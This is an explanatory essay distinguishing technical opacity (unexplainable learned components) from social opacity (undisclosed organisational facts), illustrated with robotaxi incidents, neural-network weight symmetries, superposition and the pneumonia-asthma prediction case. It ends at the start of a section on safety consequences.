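# Technical and Social Opacity in AI Systems: What Engineers Cannot Know and What the Public Is Not Told

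## What is a black box, and for whom?

People call an artificial intelligence (AI) system a black box when they can observe what goes into it and what comes out, but cannot see or cannot understand what happens in between. The phrase covers two different complaints. Suppose a robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers without a driver, hits a cyclist one night because its vision software classified him as a shadow. Engineers may well be unable to explain why the software did that, even with access to every file in the company. But somebody approved running the car at night with no employee aboard, presumably on the basis of some document, and that person could explain the decision.

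Technical opacity means that nobody, not even engineers with full access, can say why a learned component produces its outputs. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules people wrote. It is usually a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. Social opacity means that outsiders cannot find out facts and decisions about a system that people inside the organisation know or could know. For example, a company that has never counted how often its cars miss cyclists after dark isn't exactly keeping the figure secret, but it could calculate it from its own logs, and outsiders could not.

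How opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it. A self-driving car's passenger, a nearby cyclist, a city official and the engineer who trained the vision network can each find out different things about the car. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who drive semi-autonomous cars, found that drivers develop rich theories of why the car behaves as it does, but that the cars' design gives them no real part in holding the software to account. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, points out that an explanation which engineers find adequate may not satisfy a sceptical campaign group. A company's own employees may also lack information. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the public record of a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car, and cites reports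 that the company limited the sharing of safety data among its staff.

Technical opacity is the extreme case, in which nobody can explain the output. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) reserves "black-box" for systems whose learned logic resists meaningful inspection "even by experts", and places the boundary on a spectrum of complexity. That seems right, because an auditor can read the coefficients of a small scoring model and see which variables raise a score, but this gradually becomes infeasible as models grow.

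### Inside an autonomous vehicle

The software of a self-driving car is usually divided into four jobs. Perception turns raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a class such as "cyclist", a position and a speed. Prediction estimates one or more paths that each object may follow over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the car that avoids those paths, and control converts it into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Uber's 2018 test cars worked roughly like this. In Macrae's account, the software classified each object it detected, predicted several paths from the object's tracking history and an assumed goal, and altered the car's plan when it identified a hazard. An error in one stage can cause errors in the stages that follow. If perception labels a cyclist as a shadow, prediction gives him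 no path, so planning does not avoid him and control correctly carries out a bad plan.

Engineers rely on machine learning most for perception, because nobody can write down what a cyclist looks like from every angle and in every light. According to Stilgoe, engineers first programmed self-driving cars with "if-then-else" rules, then turned to deep neural networks as they saw how many situations those rules would have to cover. Control mostly uses equations that people wrote and can check. Prediction and planning fall in between, and developers differ in how much of each they train. A developer can also train one network to go directly from camera images to steering, which makes nearly the whole driving system a learned component. A researcher quoted in MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* says that training on examples of safe driving yields "a fairly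 inscrutable function".

The written parts can be just as important to safety. When Uber's 2018 software detected an emergency, a rule delayed any emergency manoeuvre by one second in case the alarm was false. According to Macrae, the company wanted fewer episodes of extreme braking. An engineer who worked on the rule could have explained it in a minute, but most outsiders could learn of it only after crash investigators published their findings.

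Engineers do not always understand code that people wrote by hand. Eurozine mocks headlines from 2016 about computer systems that we no longer fully understand, because they imply that someone fully understood the earlier ones. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that a system of 200 hand-coded rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network of 200 nodes, but that it is much less clear whether this still holds at 100,000 of each. Still, a patient engineer can trace the output of written code back to lines that somebody typed for a reason, whereas tracing the output of a trained network leads to numbers set by the training process rather than by a person.

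To train a network to recognise cyclists, engineers collect images and people label the cyclists in them. The network starts with more or less random parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. A program compares the network's outputs with the labels, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Scientific American explains that the trained network predicts what a new example might be and has not memorised each one it was trained on. People choose the images, the labels and the measure of error, but the training process sets the parameters, so people do not choose which features of an image the network comes to rely on.

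Dean Pomerleau built an early driving network and mounted it on a van, where the appearance of a bridge confused it. According to Scientific American, the network had been using roadside grass to determine the direction of the road, which Pomerleau discovered by testing the software's responses to many different visual stimuli. His network was far smaller than the ones in today's cars, but the case is a reason not to read "black box" as "beyond all investigation".

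A company can look up which images it used for training, including how many showed cyclists at night and which countries' roads they came from. Jisc's *black boxes on wheels* (2021), a post from the British body that provides digital services to universities, lists training data among the things people would want to ask about a self-driving car, and mentions a warning that European and American roads may be poor preparation for driving in the rest of the world. So a full answer to "why a shadow?" would probably be mixed. Part of it might be a shortage of night-time images, which the company knows about or could find out about, and the rest might be something in the network that nobody can state.

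### Deployment decisions and the language of safety

A deployment decision is an organisation's choice about where and when to use a system, with what limits and staffing, and how much risk to accept. For a robotaxi company, the central decision is the operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers intend the system. Another is whether to keep a safety driver, an employee who watches an automated test vehicle and takes over when it fails. Macrae records that Uber went from two operators per test car to one in October 2017. Uber also chose where to test, and neural networks played no part in keeping that choice from the public. Course material from the University of York on FutureLearn, an online teaching platform, notes that Arizona required no permit and that Uber had been testing there for several months before the public knew.

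*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a good reason to count such choices as facts about an AI system. It defines these systems as technical artefacts together with human agents and institutions, because hazards arise from the combination. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car's failure to detect cyclists in the dark. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures and that someone has decided to accept. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

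Residual risk, by definition, involves a person who decides whether to accept it, even when the system is technically opaque. If nobody can explain why the network misses some cyclists, the company's estimate of the risk is less certain and has to rely on test results, but a manager must still review the estimate and decide whether to approve the night service. Saying that nobody understands the network therefore doesn't answer the question of who approved the service, though in a press statement it could easily seem to.

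Opacity matters more in safety-critical autonomous systems, which act without moment-by-moment human control and can kill, injure or do serious damage when they fail. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of military software that identifies objects. While a human decides what to do next, a wrong identification doesn't lead to action by itself, and people can usually constrain the software or turn it off. If the same software is built into a weapon that selects and engages targets, the error may lead to a mistaken attack that no one foresaw. A robotaxi is closer to the weapon, because it brakes or fails to brake before anyone could intervene.

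In the blog essay *Part 1*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2017) observes that current safety assurance methods assume a certified system will never change, whereas a system that learns changes by definition. This objection is strongest against a car that keeps learning in service. If the company freezes the network before release, the car on the road has the same network that the testers examined, at least until the next update. Freezing the network does not address Winfield's other worry. He told Scientific American that after a serious accident it is "simply not acceptable" to tell an investigator or a judge that the makers do not understand why the car did what it did.

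Investigators have already been close to that position. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida and killed the man at the wheel, Joshua Brown. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* reports that the following year a staff member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, said the data showed that the car had not detected the truck, but "it was not sufficient to let us know why". It is unclear from this remark which kind of opacity prevented an explanation. The car may have recorded too little, or perhaps no recording would have explained the failure.

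### Where the term comes from

"Black box" was originally a neutral term in engineering. The modern usage grew out of radar research during the Second World War, when the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, filters and receivers in black-speckled cases. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the idea. He imagined an experimenter who flips the switches on a sealed device of alien origin, notes what happens, and eventually learns to predict its behaviour without opening it. Engineers often could open the box but see no need to. *Unknowing Algorithms*, a chapter on how scholars have used the term, quotes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who in 1972 described the black box as a shorthand in which engineers draw one box in place of a group of parts and label it with what the parts are supposed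 to do.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many internal structures can give an electrical network the same external behaviour, so a record of inputs and outputs, however long, cannot identify the mechanism that produced it. This hardly matters for an amplifier, because somebody has the circuit diagram.

Nobody has a readable equivalent of a trained network, and when applied to such systems, the phrase "black box" began to express a worry. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden was asking for programs that are "intelligible and explicit", so that humans would stay in control. In 1996, in a passage that MIRI quotes, the philosopher of computing Blay Whitby argued that the safety issues of older, hand-coded AI "are as nothing" beside those of newer approaches such as neural nets and genetic algorithms (which breed programs by mutation and selection).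 To Whitby, such software seemed almost by definition "inscrutable". One can know that it works, and test it on a number of cases, but will not typically be able to know exactly how it works. Whitby was describing technical opacity, without using the term, some two decades before the cars in question were on public roads.

Sociologists, meanwhile, were using "black box" to describe something that people do. In 1979 Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar wrote, as *Unknowing Algorithms* recounts, that money, authority and confidence keep certain kinds of knowledge from being open to question. Latour later described "blackboxing" as an effect of success. When a machine runs well, people attend only to its inputs and outputs and lose sight of the work and choices behind it, even if nobody conceals them. After a year of uneventful trips, a robotaxi service would become a black box in Latour's sense because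 riders would have stopped asking how it came to be there. Accidents reverse the process, and Stilgoe values them because they can expose the rules and assumptions that shaped the box.

*The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, made deliberate concealment a prominent topic. The book is mainly about search engines, finance and the scoring of people's reputations. Pasquale compares the effect of this concealment to a one-way mirror, through which firms watch people who cannot look back. He also draws on another meaning of "black box", the recording device that, as Scientific American remarks, many people associate with aeroplanes. The general name for this is an event recorder, a device or log that stores what a system sensed, decided and did, for use after an incident. It is a little unfortunate that "black box" can mean both something nobody can see into and the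 first thing investigators open. Alan Rubel, who reviewed the book, wondered what the metaphor contributed and whether Pasquale's black boxes had anything in common besides obscurity, which could fairly be asked of the whole literature.

The pairing of "technically" and "socially" black-box has no established first use and is best taken as a convenient label for a distinction that writers have drawn under several names. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, separated intentional secrecy, technical illiteracy and the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) traces opacity to both proprietary technology and model complexity. Macrae wants transparency to extend beyond the technology to the human activities and organisational processes around it, and Jisc goes further, suggesting that the transparency of the box may matter less than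 the transparency of the decision-making. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, complains that journalists describe simple and complex systems alike as black boxes. It notes that many of the applications that became notorious for bias ran on regressions and decision trees that a specialist can read, so they were not technical black boxes.

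## How to tell technical opacity from social opacity

It makes little sense to call a whole robotaxi service technically or socially opaque, because some facts about it are open to everyone and others to nobody at all. It is more useful to take one question about the service at a time, such as how often its cars miss cyclists, and to ask two things about it:

1. Could anyone with full access answer it today?
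2. Do the people who bear or supervise the risk have the answer?

Full access means having all the code, logs and documents, the trained network itself, and the right to question every employee. Even this does not guarantee understanding. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers typically have the parameter values of their trained systems, yet are often the first to call for explanations of them. "Today" means with existing records and methods. The answer is therefore yes if an engineer would need a week to search the logs, and no if everyone would have to wait for a research breakthrough.

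Some cases fall between technical and social opacity. Zednik starts from a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know everything relevant to explaining it. Humphreys also says that there are things an agent cannot know, but he means that the agent cannot know them in practice, given its time, money and computing power. A large company may therefore be able to answer a question that a small one cannot.

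The second question can have different answers for different groups. Zednik borrows a list of roles that other researchers developed for a bank's loan software. It includes the "decision-subject", to whom the decision applies, and the "examiner", who tests or investigates the system. A cyclist is a sort of decision-subject, though unlike a loan applicant, the cyclist didn't apply for anything. A regulator is an examiner. If a company gives the regulator its crash data in confidence, the answer is yes for the regulator and no for the cyclist.

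### The four combinations

If both answers are yes, the fact is open. In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its software after Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, a figure anyone can get from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Opacity is social when insiders could answer a question but the people at risk cannot. In 2023 San Francisco wanted to know how often driverless cars stopped unexpectedly in its streets. The City & County of San Francisco's slide presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) gave a count of almost 600 reported incidents since driverless operations began, "likely a fraction of actual incidents". It added that the two operators, Cruise and Waymo, did not disclose their counts. A car stopped in traffic can't be hard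 to find in a company's logs, so presumably either company could have produced a much better count.

Opacity is technical if nobody has the answer and nobody could get it with existing methods. The vision network that mistook a cyclist for a shadow is an example, to the extent that the reason lies in its trained parameters. Publishing every file would give the cyclist the parameters the engineers already have, but neither would have an explanation.

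In the remaining, rarer combination, outsiders sometimes know about a failure that the engineers have not noticed. *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (FOX 7 Austin) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed its bus camera footage after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Georgia. The district found Waymo cars illegally passing its own buses, which its drivers had not reported. Waymo then wrote to the district that software updates to resolve the issue were in place as of 5 November 2025. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's letter.

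So for a while the people who ran the buses apparently knew that the repair had not fully worked, while the company believed it had. This is uncertain because Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates the software update to 17 November, and some of the five violations may have happened before then. But another incident followed in January 2026, after the recall.

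This example is imperfect, because an engineer who already suspected the fault could probably have found the violations in the cars' recordings. Effects outside the car are better examples. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes an emergency scene where a Cruise car was stuck for more than six minutes. The car's log would show how long the delay lasted, but not how it affected the people working around the car.

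San Francisco's firefighters recorded such encounters with robotaxis as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June 2023, when the fire department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports, according to the local news site Mission Local (2023). Mission Local obtained some 15 reports of robotaxis interfering with fire vehicles or emergency scenes, the city's slides mention about 50 in 2023, and Understanding AI cites more than 60. Understanding AI divides its figure by the more than 4 million miles that the two companies' cars had driven in the city that year, which gives roughly 15 reports per million miles. This rate is more useful than a collection of anecdotes, but it includes only the encounters that firefighters reported.

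Companies may not listen to people who have this sort of knowledge. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* criticizes the designers of semi-autonomous cars for treating drivers as sources of data rather than as people with "valuable contextual knowledge". A firefighter, who has no contract with the company, would probably find it harder than a driver to get a fault noticed.

### Burrell's three forms and Müller's two

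In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy and the opacity of machine learning itself. She is writing about software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. She attributes the third form to the characteristics of learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to work.

Of Burrell's three forms of opacity, secrecy and technical illiteracy are social, and the third is technical. Secrecy is clearly social because insiders have the answer. Technical illiteracy is less obvious because nobody need be hiding anything. If a company publishes a 400-page test report that a cyclist cannot follow, trained people can still answer the cyclist's question, so the opacity is social, although the cyclist needs an explanation of the report rather than a court order to release it.

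Hand-written code can also grow too large for anyone to understand, which slightly complicates the distinction. But an engineer can still trace how such code produces its outputs, so "hard to read" describes it better than "technically opaque".

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, draws nearly the same distinction, starting from the study of privacy. His "shallow" opacity corresponds to social opacity. The person affected does not know how a system reached its output, but the institution using it could find out, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". In "standard" opacity, which corresponds to technical opacity, the experts do not know either, because a machine learning system found the patterns by itself.

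Müller says that shallow opacity depends on a decision by a party that could find a justification "if it wanted", so it includes answers that the institution has never looked up. He also says that opacity for experts concerns what they can know after research, as well as what they know now. This standard is stricter than the "today" in the two-question test. A fact that engineers will be able to work out next year, with better tools, is technically opaque on that test but perhaps not on Müller's.

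He adds a third category, "deep" opacity, for what nobody could know even with the best efforts. His example is what a dataset might reveal once someone combines it with other data or applies a method not yet invented. A robotaxi company, for instance, cannot promise that no future method will identify the passers-by in its street video. Deep opacity falls outside the distinction between technical and social opacity because it concerns what the data contain rather than why a learned component produced an output.

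### Six questions about a robotaxi service

The table applies the test to an imaginary service, on the assumption that the company publishes only what the law requires.

| Question | Could anyone with full access answer it today? | Do riders, neighbours or regulators have the answer? | Kind of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved driving at night with no employee aboard, and on what evidence? | Yes | Rarely | Social |
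| How many remote operators are on duty, and what training do they get? | Yes | Rarely | Social |
| Why did the network take this cyclist for a shadow? | Only in part | No | Mostly technical |
| How often do the cars miss cyclists after dark? | Yes, with some work | No | Social, even if nobody has counted |
| Did the last update fix the fault with school buses? | Only in part | Only in part | Mixed |
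| Why did a car brake hard last spring, if the recorder stored too little? | No | No | Mixed |

The question about remote operators matters because the answer can change how people interpret a failure. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in January. When other vehicles went past the bus, the car's software prompted a remote human operator to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator said no, and the car drove past. The company could look up the prompt and the operator's answer, but a bystander would probably have blamed the vision network and might have concluded that the failure could not be explained. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote operators.

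The question about the cyclist mistaken for a shadow is mostly, but not entirely, technical, because the company has records of its training images and tests. A company that answers the whole question with "nobody can know" is exaggerating.

Nobody may know how many cyclists the network missed. A missed cyclist leaves no entry in the car's list of detected objects, so someone has to go back over the recordings, by eye or with the help of another sensor, to count the misses. The company may have decided not to pay for this, in which case the opacity is social. From outside, it looks the same as technical opacity, since everybody, including the chief engineer, can truthfully say that they do not know. White and Lidskog, two environmental sociologists, ask how people approach what remains unknown about AI's risks, as well as what they know. One approach is to decide not to count, which managers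 may find convenient because nobody can later ask them about a figure that does not exist.

Software that anyone can read can also have effects that its operators don't know about. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* gives the example of a written rule that refuses a benefit to applicants who have been continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule is clear, but it may discriminate against women who took maternity leave, and an agency won't know whether it does until it checks the results.

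Neither Waymo nor the Austin school district can fully determine alone whether Waymo's cars handle stopped school buses better than human drivers do. Axios reports that Waymo believed its update had made them better. The district has the violations on video, about 20 of them by Waymo's cars, and School Transportation News puts the district's total for all vehicles at a little over 7,000 a year. Twenty is a small share of that, but a fair comparison also requires knowing how often a Waymo car meets a stopped bus, which Waymo could presumably work out and the district could not. Combining the two sets of figures would give a violation rate, but it would not guarantee what a car will do at the next bus.

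The unexplained braking is the hardest of the six to classify. If the moment wasn't properly recorded, no amount of access will recover it, so the answer to the first question is no. Yet somebody chose what the event recorder would store. The 2016 Tesla crash that Issues in Science and Technology describes may be an example. Here it helps to ask whether the company could have arranged beforehand to know what happened. If it could have, the gap comes from a deployment decision, even though nobody can fill it now.

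### Kroll's objection: nothing is wholly inscrutable

Some writers think the distinction accepts too readily that systems can be technically opaque. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error, because it focuses on the machine and leaves out the people who built it for a purpose. Somebody decided the system was good enough for that purpose, and outsiders can examine that decision.

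Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system without following its inner mechanism, and names them after two ways of defining a collection in logic. An intensional definition gives a rule for membership, and an extensional one lists the members. Understanding a system intensionally means knowing what its designers wanted it to do, how they tried to achieve it, and what alternatives they rejected. Understanding it extensionally means measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. An advertising company may be unable to say why its system showed someone a particular advertisement, but it knows the system makes money because it measures how often people click.

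His best example is COMPAS, a program that scores arrested people for their risk of being arrested again. ProPublica reporters audited the scores and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Later work showed that this disparity followed mathematically from the two groups' arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Nobody had to explain individual scores to find the harm or its cause.

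Kroll concludes from this that opacity results from power. If a company applies machine learning to a pile of data without asking what the results should capture, he considers the resulting inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and would call the use of such inadequate technology malpractice. Some legal scholars compare its effects to pollution and treat them as unforeseeable, which he says "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". He also rejects complexity as an excuse, since aircraft are complex and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety.

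Much of this is right, and it fits the table, where people hold most of the answers. Longo and Kudina (2026) reach a related conclusion through political philosophy in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. They argue that talk of black boxes confuses how a system works with what is at stake in it, and mention drivers who learned to game Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. Similarly, the firefighters in San Francisco did not need to see any code to judge that a car was in their way.

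But an engineer can have both of Kroll's kinds of understanding, knowing that the designers wanted the network to detect cyclists and that it detects 99 in 100, and still not know why it missed the hundredth. Nobody can derive a single miss from a stated requirement and some arithmetic, as was possible with the COMPAS disparity. This matters for safety because an engineer who doesn't know what caused a miss can't be sure which other situations share that cause. Measured outcomes help only to the extent that future situations resemble the measured ones.

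Kroll himself grants that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, that audits can never be sure of uncovering how a system works, and that methods for testing machine learning from the inside are far from settled. He also admits that the people who need information about a system's design generally do not have it. His claim that no system is wholly inscrutable is therefore compatible with technical opacity, as long as the term means only that we don't know why a learned component produces its outputs. He refutes the inference that the whole service is inscrutable because nobody knows why the network produced a given output.

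Müller says that people who ask why a system rejected them usually want reasons that justify the decision more than an account of what caused it. This distinction may explain some of the disagreement. Kroll's method is good at supplying justifications, or at showing that there are none, but a crash investigator also wants to know the cause.

### Can the two kinds be separated at all?

Writers who treat a system as a combination of machinery, people and institutions can object to separating technical from social opacity. If engineers cannot explain a network that controls a car's brakes, a company still chose to put it there, and that is a deployment decision like any other. On this view, technical opacity is indirectly social opacity, and a test that separates the two will let companies classify their own choices as technical. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque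 AI-Enabled Systems* supports the premise that using an opaque system is a choice. It holds that the first and most important judgement is whether to deploy such a system at all, and that, other things being equal, the default answer should be no. Deploying one requires a clear gain, such as better outcomes or less work for the same result.

Humphreys's practical notion of impossibility makes the objection stronger. If what engineers can know depends on time, money and computing power, then it depends on the budgets managers set. A company that spends nothing on studying its networks will have more technical opacity than one that spends heavily. Secrecy can also add to technical opacity by keeping out independent researchers who might have found an explanation.

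A decision can produce ignorance without being the same thing as that ignorance. People can question a developer about her choice to build houses on a flood plain, but her answers will not reveal whether the river will flood next spring. Similarly, why a company used a particular network is a separate question from why that network missed a cyclist, even if the second question would never have come up without the company's choice. A court can order the company to explain its choice, but if the court orders it to explain why the network missed the cyclist, the company will have to either start a research project or make up a plausible answer.

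The available alternatives also matter. No one knows how to write a reliable cyclist detector by hand, so a robotaxi company could not have chosen a transparent one of equal quality. It could have chosen a smaller operating domain, a safety driver or no service. People can defend or criticise those choices, but none of them would have made the network explainable.

The distinction works for individual questions about a system, but not for classifying whole systems or assigning blame. Each answer also needs a date, because a new method or a better recorder can let engineers answer a question they couldn't answer before.

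## What engineers cannot learn from inside a neural network

An engineer with full access to a robotaxi's vision network can print all of its weights, the parameters that training sets. She can also record each neuron's output for the image in which the network missed the cyclist, and rerun the calculation as often as she likes. She has all of the arithmetic, but no translation of it into terms such as "dark jacket" or "no rear light". Two examples small enough to work out on paper show why the weights don't provide one.

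### Two sets of weights, one function

A small network might have one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The neuron multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Engineers call this kind of neuron a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network then multiplies what the neuron passes on by a second weight.

A network with weights (2, 3) turns an input of 5 into 10 in the neuron and 30 at the output. A network with weights (6, 1) turns the same input into 30 in the neuron, and it stays 30 at the output. Both networks output zero for negative inputs. Because 3 × max(0, 2x) = 1 × max(0, 6x) for every x, no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two networks. An engineer who used the first weight to measure how much the input matters would get 2 from one network and 6 from the other, although the input matters equally in both.

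*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out the general rule that multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts the equivalent versions of a network. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled independently, and a layer of d neurons can also be arranged in d! orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1). Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes other changes with no effect, such as adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. An engineer could study that neuron at length before noticing that the network's output doesn't depend on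 it.

This freedom does not by itself make a network unintelligible. Engineers could agree on a standard scale and order for the neurons, much as surveyors measure heights from sea level. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks trained on the same data from different starting points end up with very different weights but compute similar functions, and that much of the distance between their weights may disappear once someone matches up the neurons. The example shows only that a weight has no meaning apart from the weights around it. Even with standard conventions, engineers would still have to find out what each neuron stands for.

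### Three features in two neurons

Researchers call a property of the input that a network represents, such as a wheel or a reflective strip, a feature. If each neuron stood for one feature, engineers could label the neurons and read off what the network had detected. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues used very small networks to show why this often fails. A network can store more features than it has neurons, which they call superposition.

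Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative, and must represent three features, A, B and C. If the two outputs are the axes of a graph, each feature is an arrow from the origin. When the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. A then points to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87).

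The next layer measures how strongly A is present by multiplying each neuron's output by the matching coordinate of A and adding the results. If only A is present, the sum is 1. If only B is present, the sum should be 0, but it is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, because the two features overlap. A ReLU in the next layer can correct this particular error by turning −0.5 into 0.

No such repair works when several features occur together. If A and B are both present at full strength, the layer's outputs are (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer reads each feature at half strength. If A, B and C are all present, the three arrows cancel and both neurons put out zero, as they would for an empty image. An engineer who looks at only one neuron learns even less. The first neuron puts out −0.5 for both B and C, so the engineer can't tell from that value which of them caused it.

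Training produces such arrangements because they reduce the average error. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and storing more of them is worth an occasional mistake. Large networks can store many more features this way, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

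Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but there is some evidence from larger ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Other neurons in vision networks are easier to label, such as some that respond to curves, but neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Features may not even be simple arrows. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which meaningful features had a more complicated geometry.

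When two features never appeared together in training, the toy networks tended to store them in opposite directions, so that each cancelled the other. If the vision networks in cars do the same, they will be most likely to make mistakes on combinations that were missing from their training, such as a cyclist with a ladder on his shoulder. This is speculation about real cars, and an engineer could not check it by looking at the weights.

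Knowing what data went into a network does not let an engineer explain its weights. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adopts the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity, which is essentially technical opacity, and training opacity, which means that experts cannot say how the data led to the weights. Training is so sensitive to small changes, including the order in which the examples arrive, that nobody can work out the final weights from the dataset without running the training.

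### The pneumonia network

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They rejected the most accurate model because they could not see what it had learned (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight and adds up the weighted facts. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On a second dataset, the network was ahead by only about 0.02.

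The project also tried a method that learns explicit rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a later talk that asthmatics also tend to see a doctor sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

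The researchers assumed the neural network had learned this pattern because the rule-based method had, but nobody found it in the network itself. They knew they could correct it by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabeling the asthmatics in the data as deaths. They rejected the network anyway, because they could not know what else it had learned that might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

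Their suspicion later gained some support. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a model made up of one curve for each fact, plus a few for pairs of facts. A doctor can check whether each curve makes sense. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original study had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for a similar reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, states the belief that the 1990s network had also learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease.

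Ordinary testing would not have exposed any of this. Researchers test a model on patients held back from training, but those patients came from the same hospitals, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and survived. A model that has learned the dangerous pattern therefore scores higher on the test. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment. Presumably the insurer only wants to know what will happen if hospitals keep treating patients as they do now.

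Rejecting the network may not have been the right decision. Logistic regression was clearly worse on one of the datasets, so it must have ranked some patients wrongly whom the network would have ranked correctly. Without a trial, nobody can say which choice would have saved more lives. The newer, readable model avoids the dilemma, at least on the dataset that Caruana and colleagues re-examined. It scored 0.857 there, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, whose results are hard to read.

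But this solution suits data that comes as a table of meaningful facts. A doctor can interpret a curve for "asthma", but an engineer can learn nothing about cyclists from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. The hospital case is also only partly one of technical opacity. Any doctor on the wards could have explained why asthmatics did well, but nobody could look into the network and list which hospital habits it had learned as if they were facts about the disease.

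### From missing reasons to safety problems

A robotaxi company with an unexplained network faces the same difficulty as those researchers. That difficulty affects several tasks that safety engineers normally assume they can do.

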